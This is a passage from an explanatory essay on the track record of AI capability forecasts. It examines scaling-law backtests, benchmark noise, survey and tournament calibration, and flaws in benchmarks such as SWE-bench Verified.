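n(1 − r)/(1 + r) = 100 × 0.1/1.9 ≈ 5.3.

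(The formula is an approximation for long series. The exact figure for 100 checkpoints is 5.8.)

Saving checkpoints twice as often would not help. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints would rise to √0.9, or about 0.95, so the 200 checkpoints would still carry only as much information as about 5.3 independent ones.

The five are also independent only as measurements of the same run. Suppose half of the variance in each error comes from something that affects the whole run, such as a new training method, and the serial correlation of 0.9 applies to the other half. The 100 checkpoints then count as only about 1.7 independent outcomes for judging the forecaster, and this number could not rise above 2 however long the run continued.

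Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied how closely variation between checkpoints matches variation between runs. They trained ten models with different starting values and ten with different data orders, each with about 1 billion parameters, and evaluated 3,200 checkpoints. They defined a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of its score over the last few checkpoints, divided by the average score. Scores on noisier benchmarks also varied more between models with different starting values (R² = 0.82) and between models with different data orders (R² = 0.86).

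Developers can therefore identify noisy benchmarks without extra training runs. But a high R² shows only that benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also tend to have more seed noise. Scores could vary twice as much between seeds as between checkpoints on every benchmark, and R² would still be 1, so a tester would need to compare the sizes of the two before using checkpoint noise as an error bar for seed noise.

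Comparing scores across checkpoints can reveal noise that repeating the test on the final checkpoint would miss. Heineman and colleagues found that some benchmarks, including the yes/no test BoolQ, have little statistical noise from their questions, but their scores fluctuate a lot between checkpoints.

This noise also limits how precisely a forecast can be judged. The researchers used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's scores varied more across its last 30 checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.65. If a score typically moves by two points between checkpoints, a forecast that misses the final score by one point may have been that close by luck.

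Averaging the last checkpoints of the small models reduced the prediction error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. On GSM8K, the error fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, but on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, it stayed at 8.4%. Both errors are for a measure based on the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Averaging can't correct a curve that has the wrong shape, because it only reduces noise.

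Checkpoints are more useful for making forecasts than for testing forecasters. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Including checkpoints from the middle of training made the predictions substantially more accurate. They also found that results varied enough between random seeds that several small models were sometimes more useful than one large model.

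### Cai and colleagues' study of 170 model families

Model families vary in more ways than seeds or checkpoints do. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) used results for 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Their statistical method gives each family four hidden abilities, which they associated with mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning.

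The abilities of an individual model are

θ = αₗ + βᵀx,

where x contains the logarithms of the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and the product of those logarithms. The coefficients β are the same for every family, so families start at different levels but gain equally from scale. The expected score on benchmark j is

γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ)σ(λⱼᵀθ + bⱼ),

where γⱼ is the score from guessing, λⱼ measures how much the benchmark depends on each ability, bⱼ sets how easy it is, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the previous section. Actual scores vary around this value according to a beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 1.

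The researchers proved that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, with the number of models per family and the number of benchmarks fixed. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of families. Adding models to existing families doesn't have this effect, because the method treats each family's abilities as one random draw. A second Llama 3 model provides more information about Llama 3 but not about how much the next family will differ from it. Similarly, adding tasks to an evaluation round provides more information about that round but not about how much the next one will differ.

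The 170 families are less independent than the method assumes. Cai and colleagues count a fine-tuned model (one that someone has trained further) as a different family from the original, so seven "Calme" versions of Qwen 2 count as seven families.

To test the method, the researchers withheld ten models (eleven, according to a figure caption), including the largest versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, and calculated 95% prediction intervals for their scores. They say "nearly all" of the intervals contained the actual scores, but they don't report a coverage rate. "Nearly all" is consistent with coverage of 95%, or somewhat lower or higher.

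The fitting data included smaller models from the same families, so it already contained evidence about each family's abilities. The ten models also came from only six developers. Even if every interval had contained its score and each developer counted as one independent trial, the 95% lower confidence bound on the chance that all the intervals would contain their scores for another developer would be only 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%.

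A forecast for a new family would be much less certain. Suppose a benchmark depends on one ability with λ = 1, guessing does not help, and an average family would score 50% at the planned size. The method sets each ability's standard deviation across families to 1, so the middle 95% of new families would have expected scores between 12% and 88%. A result for one small model in the family would narrow this range considerably, but someone forecasting a new developer's first release has no such result.

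Cai and colleagues reported coverage rates from simulations, but these were for 95% confidence intervals on the method's parameters, not for predicted scores. They ran 200 simulations for each setting, with between 100 and 200 families in each. Coverage ranged from 91% to 100% for β, which measures the effects of size and data, but was sometimes much lower for the easiness parameters b. In the worst case, it fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. In theory, coverage should approach 95% as families are added. A small bias in the estimates might explain the drop, because it would cause more misses as the intervals became narrower.

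An appendix compares average errors instead of intervals. The new method with four abilities missed by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 14.2 for a formula that used only computing power. A simpler formula, with computing power and a starting level for each family, missed by 4.8 points. Knowing the family clearly helped, but the more elaborate method did not predict scores better than the simpler one. (The appendix says that the test models' whole families were absent from the fitting data. It is unclear how the simpler formula could then have estimated their starting levels.)

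Forecasts for model families from the same period can also be wrong for the same reason. If several developers adopt a new training method in the same year, a forecaster may underestimate all their models. Testing a forecast on many families can show whether it depends too much on one developer's choices, but it still takes several periods to learn how often the whole field will develop unexpectedly.

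### Do small models predict larger ones?

Developers can test a scaling relation on models much larger than the ones they fitted it to. These tests can cover a much wider range of computing power than one release and the next, and researchers can keep the training method fixed. A common formula for loss, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is

L = E + A/s^a + B/t^b,

where s is the number of parameters, t is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants to fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

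Some recent predictions of loss have been very accurate. Delphi used data from 81 small models to predict the loss of seven larger training runs, the largest of which took 333 times as much computing power as any of the small ones. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's earlier forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats, the unit of loss. That corresponds to misjudging the typical probability a model gives to the next piece of text by about 2%. A Chinchilla formula fitted to the small models had an average error of 0.149 nats, about eight times as large.

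*Meta Models* also tests a method that learns corrections to the Chinchilla formula from the settings of the small runs, and its average error was 0.009 nats. But the seven runs used only three amounts of computing power, with three seeds at each of the two smaller amounts and one at the largest. The errors were 0.005 and 0.006 nats at the smaller amounts and 0.032 at the largest, so the average gives each of the smaller amounts, where prediction was easier, three times as much weight as the largest. Weighting the three amounts equally would raise the average error to 0.014 nats.

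The choice of formula can greatly change the prediction error on the same data. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used small models to predict the loss of three larger ones, with up to 12 billion parameters, on the word-prediction test LAMBADA. A formula that assumed loss would keep falling towards zero had an average error of 22%. Adding a minimum loss reduced the error to 6%, and to 10% for a second set of models. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which also uses the Delphi data, searches for the highest prediction among formulas that fit the small models acceptably. This can show when several reasonable fits disagree about a larger model, but all of them could still be wrong.

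Benchmark scores are often harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, showed no clear trend, fluctuated heavily or rose suddenly. The 39% comes from one collection of models and counts only trends that are straight lines after a simple transformation, so it is not a success rate for forecasts in general.

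The same task could also look predictable in one study and not in another. When the researchers compared results on ten tasks with those from a second study, three tasks showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, for example, improved steadily in one study but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices. The second study's 200 checkpoints came from only 25 combinations of model size and training data, eight from each.

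Small models often score close to zero on hard benchmarks, so there is no trend to extend. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard formula to models with at most a thousandth of its computing power, and the predicted score was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to a tenth of its computing power only reduced the error to 12 points.

The researchers instead give the small models hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that these models score above zero. They measure scores at many hint levels, fit one S-shaped curve relating the scores to computing power and hint level, and use it to predict a larger model's score with no hint. On GSM8K, this brought the error for the largest Delphi model below three points. Across the model families and benchmarks in the study, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

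This is a promising way to get information from models that would otherwise all fail, but the researchers already had the large models' scores when they tested it. The most accurate GSM8K forecast also used a stronger "teacher" model, which had the solution and influenced the small models' choice of words. The method would need further tests that forecast the scores of models that do not exist yet.

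*Predict before you train* (2026), a particle physics study, fitted a formula to small models of particle collisions, then used it to predict the loss of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much computing power. The largest error was 0.66%. Predicting before training removes the advantage of knowing the results, but all five models used the same training method, so the study did not test the formula against the changes in method that often separate one AI release from the next.

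The same limit applies to many forecasts of language models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicts the scores of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, from 16 smaller ones. The small models used less than 1% of the large ones' computing power but shared their architecture and mix of training data. A developer who plans to keep both unchanged can run such a test before training the large model. Outsiders who forecast the next release usually don't know what the developer will change, how much computing power it will use or when it will release the model. Success at predicting a larger Delphi model is therefore good evidence that forecasts about the Delphi training method are reliable, but weak evidence that forecasts of next year's leading models are.

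## What do past forecasts of AI capabilities show so far?

Year-ahead forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been close, but some have missed by 20 percentage points. Forecasters underestimated progress in some periods and overestimated it in others. Very few published records include a test of whether the forecasters' probabilities were calibrated. Many of the records cover a single evaluation round, and several cover the same round.

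### A backtest of six statistical methods

Pimpale and colleagues, whose errors we used earlier to help estimate ρ, compared six methods of predicting the highest scores on six benchmarks, using data from 38 language models that anyone can download. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computing power used to train it. Two methods fit an S-shaped curve directly from this input to the benchmark score. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score. The general measure is either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

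The researchers sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They then used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each method to the first group and testing it on the second, then fitting it to the first two and testing it on the third, and finally fitting it to the first three and testing it on the fourth. They scored the methods only on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten or, for methods based on computing power, those that no model with less computing power had beaten. The table gives the root mean square errors in percentage points.

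| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

These figures measure how close the predictions were, but not whether they were calibrated. If the best method's errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero, a forecaster who added 13.5 points on either side of each prediction would have calibrated 90% intervals. Adding only 5 points to the same predictions would leave the error at 8.2 points, but the intervals would contain only 46% of outcomes.

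Choosing the lowest of six errors also tends to favour a lucky method. One method did clearly worse than the rest, with an error of 19.7 points, and the other five average 10.5. Suppose those five are equally good, with a true error of 10.5 points, and each measured error carries as much information as 15 independent results. The standard error of each measurement would then be 10.5/√30, or 1.9 points. If luck affected the five independently, the lowest error would average 8.3 points and the highest 12.7. The actual values were 8.2 and 12.5.

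So luck alone could produce the differences between those five methods. The example is rough, because the researchers tested every method on the same benchmarks, which would reduce the differences in error due to luck. But there were few frontier models, so assuming 15 independent results may be too generous.

Judging by the release dates in the dataset, all three test periods fell between January and September 2024. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some periods lasted only two months and that the backtest provides little evidence about longer forecasts. Some of the data also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had the highest Elo rating, is listed at 1% on MATH Level 5, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B is listed at 17%. If a grading fault caused this, it added errors unrelated to forecasting.

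### How the predictions for January 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues also made live forecasts, using models released up to December 2024 to predict January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to do longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and Cybench contains tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1. The researchers used release dates and Elo ratings, the second-best combination in the backtest, because almost all leading models had a rating but many lacked the benchmark scores needed for the best combination.

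An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. The researchers built a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for the simple scaffold and for the best public results.

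Epoch AI gives the best reported scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey for the same date.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best public results | Survey median | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The reported scores can only test the forecasts for the best public results, because there appears to be no published result from January 2026 that uses the same simple scaffold as the lower forecasts. The statistical method's forecasts for the best public results were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The gap between the 80.9% score and the simple-scaffold forecast of 54% may reflect better scaffolding rather than much faster progress than expected, since scaffolding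 alone had already made a difference of 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Cybench result is also less precise than it looks. According to Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. The forecast of 66% corresponds to about 26 tasks, six fewer than the model solved.

On RE-Bench, the forecast relied on scores from METR, which had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models. The 1.13 was Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks. The forecast was probably too low, but part of the 0.40 gap may come from these differences. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when a model would reach a score of 1, with a central estimate of around December 2026 and a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The Gemini result came about a year before the central estimate but inside the interval. The interval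 spans nearly eight years, so the result was likely to fall within it.

The survey's median forecasts were within four points of the statistical forecasts on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and both missed in the same direction on each benchmark. Because the two sets of forecasts were so similar, together they provide little more evidence than one set would.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

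The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents and asked 11 questions, all due to resolve at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) says the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so only some respondents knew about this important advance when they answered.

One of the survey's best forecasts was for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The announcement helps to explain this accuracy. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled when AI Digest combined the answers.

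The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of computer use, was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6 to 13 points. Results on four of the five benchmarks were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. The result on the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, was below it.

Forecasts about the effects of AI were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error may come from the survey's outdated starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

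Forecasters answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category. The Brier score for the three resolved forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If the three outcomes were independent and the probabilities were calibrated, all three ratings would rise 12% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of miscalibration. It is weaker still because one company made all three decisions, so the outcomes may not have been independent.

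Respondents could also give 80% intervals for the seven numerical questions. The table gives the share of valid intervals that contained the result.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

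Of all 906 intervals, 77.5% contained the result. The intervals are not independent, because they cover only seven questions and each question had only one result. If everyone had given the same calibrated 80% interval, the share containing the result would be 100% on about four questions in five and 0% on the rest. Treating the intervals as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 80%, which is too narrow and makes the respondents look almost perfectly calibrated. Averaging within each question first gives a mean of 77% with an interval of 67% to 87%, but this still assumes that the seven results were independent.

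AI Digest also checked the forecasts in May. Its *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, with 32 hours to work, had already beaten the median human expert across five RE-Bench tasks. Such interim checks can show that a forecast is heading for a miss, but the May and December results don't count as two rounds because they come from the same forecasts and share most of the same surprises.

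Individual rankings from one round can also mislead. Cotra finished third, although she overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks and predicted $17 billion of revenue. Her forecasts for the end of 2026 will provide a second round for judging her. They include a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and $110 billion of combined revenue. The organisers are also repeating the exercise, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

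### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story about AI progress up to the end of 2027. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with what happened and estimates that AI progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on how the graders combine the 15 predictions. Seven are about computing power, and the graders averaged within categories so that these seven would not dominate, which gives a pace between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders' reason for using categories is sensible, and the choice does not seem self-serving, because it makes their own scenario look worse. But the scenario did not specify in advance how much each prediction should count, so there is no single correct score.

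The same prediction can also get different grades. AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The AI Futures Project compares this with 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, only a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compares it with 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September and calls the prediction remarkably close. It also lists Opus 4.1 at 80%. The two scores for Opus 4.1 may differ because the model got a different number of attempts at each problem, and the later deadline explains some of the remaining gap between 74.5% and 82%.

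Predictions about how much AI speeds up AI research received a low grade for another reason. One of the graders explained in a comment on the website Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from the graders lowering their estimate of how large the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. Misjudging the starting point is a real error, but it is different from predicting the rate of change badly.

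Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The coding time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in one version of the project's model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in an erroneous graph that the project had published.

AI 2027 cannot be scored for calibration because it describes one possible future without giving probabilities for its individual predictions. The scenario was also faster than its writers' median forecast, so progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is evidence against the scenario but could be compatible with what the writers thought most likely.

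### What platform scores show about calibration

The forecasting platform Metaculus has a longer record. In 2023 it reviewed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI (10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users) and 88 questions about numerical values (13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users). On the yes/no questions, its median "community prediction" had a Brier score of 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined probability further from 50%, scored 0.182.

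Metaculus compares these scores with 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Suppose every forecast had been either 29% or 71% and all were calibrated. The expected score would be 0.207, and the average over 64 independent questions would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.024. The gap between 0.207 and 0.25 is 1.8 times that standard deviation. If correlation between questions merely doubled the variance of the average (a design effect of 2), the gap would be only 1.3 standard deviations, which is much weaker evidence of doing better than 0.25.

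Forecasting 50% on every question is also an easy standard to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", someone who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21 and matched the community prediction. The score also depends on which questions are included. An earlier analysis of a smaller set found a Brier score of 0.237.

To check calibration, Metaculus simulated outcomes as if the community's average probabilities were exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the simulations had scores worse than the actual score of 0.207, so the result is compatible with perfect calibration, but also with quite large errors. The simulation treated every question as independent.

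Metaculus scored forecasts of numerical values with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores for whether the result falls below each possible threshold. The community prediction's CRPS was 0.096, while a forecast that treated all values in the allowed range as equally likely scored 0.172. In a comment on the review, a Metaculus researcher said that the worst of these predictions had been overconfident. The second version made them even more confident, which may explain its slightly worse CRPS of 0.103.

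In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, and it later analysed the results (Open Philanthropy, 2023). By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Many of them probably also appear in the Metaculus review, so adding the two counts would exaggerate the evidence. Forecasters did better than a uniform distribution on about 70% of the questions. Their average logarithmic score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

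Across all the questions, the PIT values were compatible with a uniform distribution. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These opposite errors cancelled out when the questions were pooled, as the errors about coding and mathematics did in an earlier example. The difference between benchmarks and each of the other categories was statistically significant in a test that treated questions as independent.

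The computing questions were mostly about a ranking of supercomputers that scientists use largely for simulations, and the number of new papers over six months can depend on conference deadlines. The results therefore don't establish that AI was progressing quickly while investment lagged behind.

The tournament also provides some evidence that the forecasts were overconfident. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

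An earlier Metaculus tournament, in contrast, gives weak evidence of underconfidence. It had 34 resolved questions, 23 of them yes/no, and its forecasters included top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Open Philanthropy's estimate for the yes/no questions corresponds to a slope of about 2.1 in the log-odds test, where a slope above 1 means underconfidence. At that slope, events given a 70% chance would happen about 85% of the time. But the 95% interval runs from 1.0, which would mean the forecasts were calibrated, to 6.9.

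### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, from folding laundry to writing a good high-school essay. In February 2023 a reviewer for Rethink Priorities graded 32 of these milestones and judged that ten had happened, while the forecasts implied about nine. Three of the seven milestones that the researchers had given a 50% to 89% chance had happened.

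The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The reviewer describes this as fairly good and shows that the score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every milestone 1.5 times later (0.26) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29). But ten of the 32 milestones were reached, or 31%, and giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The researchers therefore got the overall pace about right but showed little ability to tell which milestones would come first. This comparison is slightly unfair to them, because nobody knew the 31% in advance and the reviewer rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

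Grading was partly a matter of judgement. After readers objected, the reviewer changed the grades for two milestones, and the score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. The forecasts also depended on the wording of the questions. The researchers gave a median of ten years when asked when there would be an even chance that AI could write a top-forty song, but they gave 27.5% when asked for the chance of this within ten years.

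All 32 grades come from one date, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reviewer thought that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. A single advance in language models could account for most of the early successes. One reader graded the same survey and also found it well calibrated, but thought that a repeat survey in 2022 had done very badly. ChatGPT reached some milestones within months that the 2022 respondents had expected to take about five years. The reader suspected that the earlier survey's success was luck.

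The clearest case of forecasters underestimating AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions between June and October 2022. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to four AI results.

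| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Fisher's method combines the probabilities of independent results into a single p-value. If each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, or at least that early, the method gives 0.008 for the superforecasters and 0.13 for the experts. The superforecasters' value would be strong evidence against their forecasts if the four results were independent, but all four depend on progress in language models, which was rapid after the tournament closed. If the same surprise explains all four, the evidence is closer to a single result to which the superforecasters gave a 10% chance.

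The fourth result also has a selection problem. Forecasters predicted the year in which an AI system would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if one succeeded. If every system had failed, the question would still be open and the forecasters would have received no credit for their caution. Without this result, the average probabilities are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts.

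The superforecasters' poor results on AI do not contradict their earlier records. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the evidence that their skill persists comes from geopolitical questions, and most of them earned the title by ranking in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Across all 38 resolved questions, they were about as accurate as the experts. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

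Forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. This makes it less likely that forecasters underestimated AI progress because they were cautious about technology in general.

Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues also published forecasts in July 2022 for the best scores on MATH and MMLU. Pimpale and colleagues cite these forecasts as an early attempt to predict leading models' scores when most researchers were predicting average performance. The forecasts can be compared with the tournament's, but they cannot be used to independently check how often such surprises occur because they cover the same two benchmarks and were made the same summer.

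The institute's newer expert panel started in June 2025 and had completed three survey waves by that November. Many of its published forecasts are for 2030, so they won't add to the record for years. One of its early reports also shows why testers need to know exactly what respondents were predicting. According to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), readers pointed out that the report had presented some answers as probabilities when respondents had not been asked for any. This is like treating a candidate's expected vote share of 55% as a 55% chance of winning. The institute changed the wording.

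### Why the misses point in different directions

Past forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Forecasters underestimated it in the 2022 tournament and on the benchmark questions that Open Philanthropy analysed. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Forecasters in 2025 overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated Cybench scores and revenue.

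Differences in who made the forecasts probably explain some of the difference in results. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 public predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and nine of the other ten overestimated progress. The collection is a convenience sample, and its compiler warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. The respondents to the 2025 survey were also unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

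The choice of questions can create a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and those that happen are spread evenly over the decade. After five years, about 25 events have happened, but no question can resolve "no" until the ten years are up. A tester who looks only at resolved questions would find that events given a 50% chance happened every time. To avoid this, the tester should include only questions whose deadlines have passed.

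Backtests of language models have a further problem called leakage, because the training data may describe the events that the model is supposed to predict. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that date limits on search engines often let in later information and that developers' stated training cutoffs are unreliable. Questions can also give away their answers. If a tester uses only resolved questions, one that asks whether a war will start before 2036 must have the answer "yes", because a "no" could not be confirmed yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had flaws of this kind. Testers often look for leakage by comparing scores on events before and after the cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that this comparison cannot separate leakage from legitimate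 knowledge of recent events. Four of the five leading models they tested did better on older questions, as leakage would cause, although every event had happened after the models' training cutoffs. Even partial leakage can greatly improve a score. If a model would give 60% to an event that happened and leaked information raises this to 80%, its Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. One remedy is to compare the model with a similar one whose training data cannot contain the answers.

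The table lists the numbers of outcomes and rounds separately for each record. Four of the records depend on what happened in 2025, so together they add roughly one round.

| Record | Outcomes | Rounds | Score | Direction of misses | Evidence on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, backtest | Frontier scores on 6 benchmarks | 3, all in 2024 | Errors of 8.2 to 19.7 points | Not reported | None |
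| Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | 3 | 1 | Off by 6 points, 16 points and 0.40 | One too high, two too low | Almost none |
| AI Digest survey, from Epoch AI | 10 | 1 | Benchmark medians off by up to 20 points | Mixed; revenue far too low | 58% to 87% of 80% intervals contained the result |
| AI 2027, from AI Futures Project | 15 | 1 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Mostly too fast | No probabilities |
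| *2025 in AI predictions* | 12 | 1 | One correct, one partly correct | Mostly too fast | Almost no probabilities |
| Metaculus review | 152 | Several; number not reported | Brier 0.207, CRPS 0.096 | Not reported | Compatible with calibration; some overconfidence |
| Prize tournament, from Open Philanthropy | 69 | Several, up to June 2023 | Logarithmic score 0.70 | Benchmarks too low; computing and papers too high | Pooled PIT values uniform; optimistic misses large |
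| Earlier tournament, from Open Philanthropy | 34 | Number not reported | Logarithmic score 1.77 on numerical questions | No clear bias | Weak sign of underconfidence |
| 2016 expert survey, from Rethink Priorities | 32 | 1 | Brier 0.21 | Text and code too slow; games and robotics too fast | About 9 expected, 10 happened |
| 2022 tournament, from Forecasting Research Institute | 4 on AI | 1 or 2 | Average probability 9.7% (superforecasters), 24.6% (experts) | Too slow | Low probabilities, perhaps from one common shock |

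## Does a good record still count when the tests, the pace or the horizon changes?

A track record is evidence about new forecasts only if the forecaster's future errors resemble the past ones. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time under familiar conditions but only 50% of the time after a major change, and there is a one-in-four chance of such a change before the next round. The expected coverage is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%. A longer record from familiar conditions would make the 90% figure more certain, but it wouldn't help estimate the coverage after a change or the chance of one.

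Researchers correct or replace the tests used in AI forecasting, the pace of progress changes, and people with a record of predicting next year's scores go on to predict the next decade.

### Corrected and withdrawn benchmarks

Several of the 2025 forecasts used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that lost much of its credibility within months of those forecasts resolving. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

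About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that solved every problem would score only 84%. A model could score higher than that, because a faulty test may accept some correct solutions and the model may remember one of them. The AI Digest survey's median forecast was 88% and the best reported score was 80.9%, so a forecaster could have been right about coding ability and still missed the score. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised problems raise them, so it is hard to tell how much of the survey's seven-point error came from misjudging AI coding ability.

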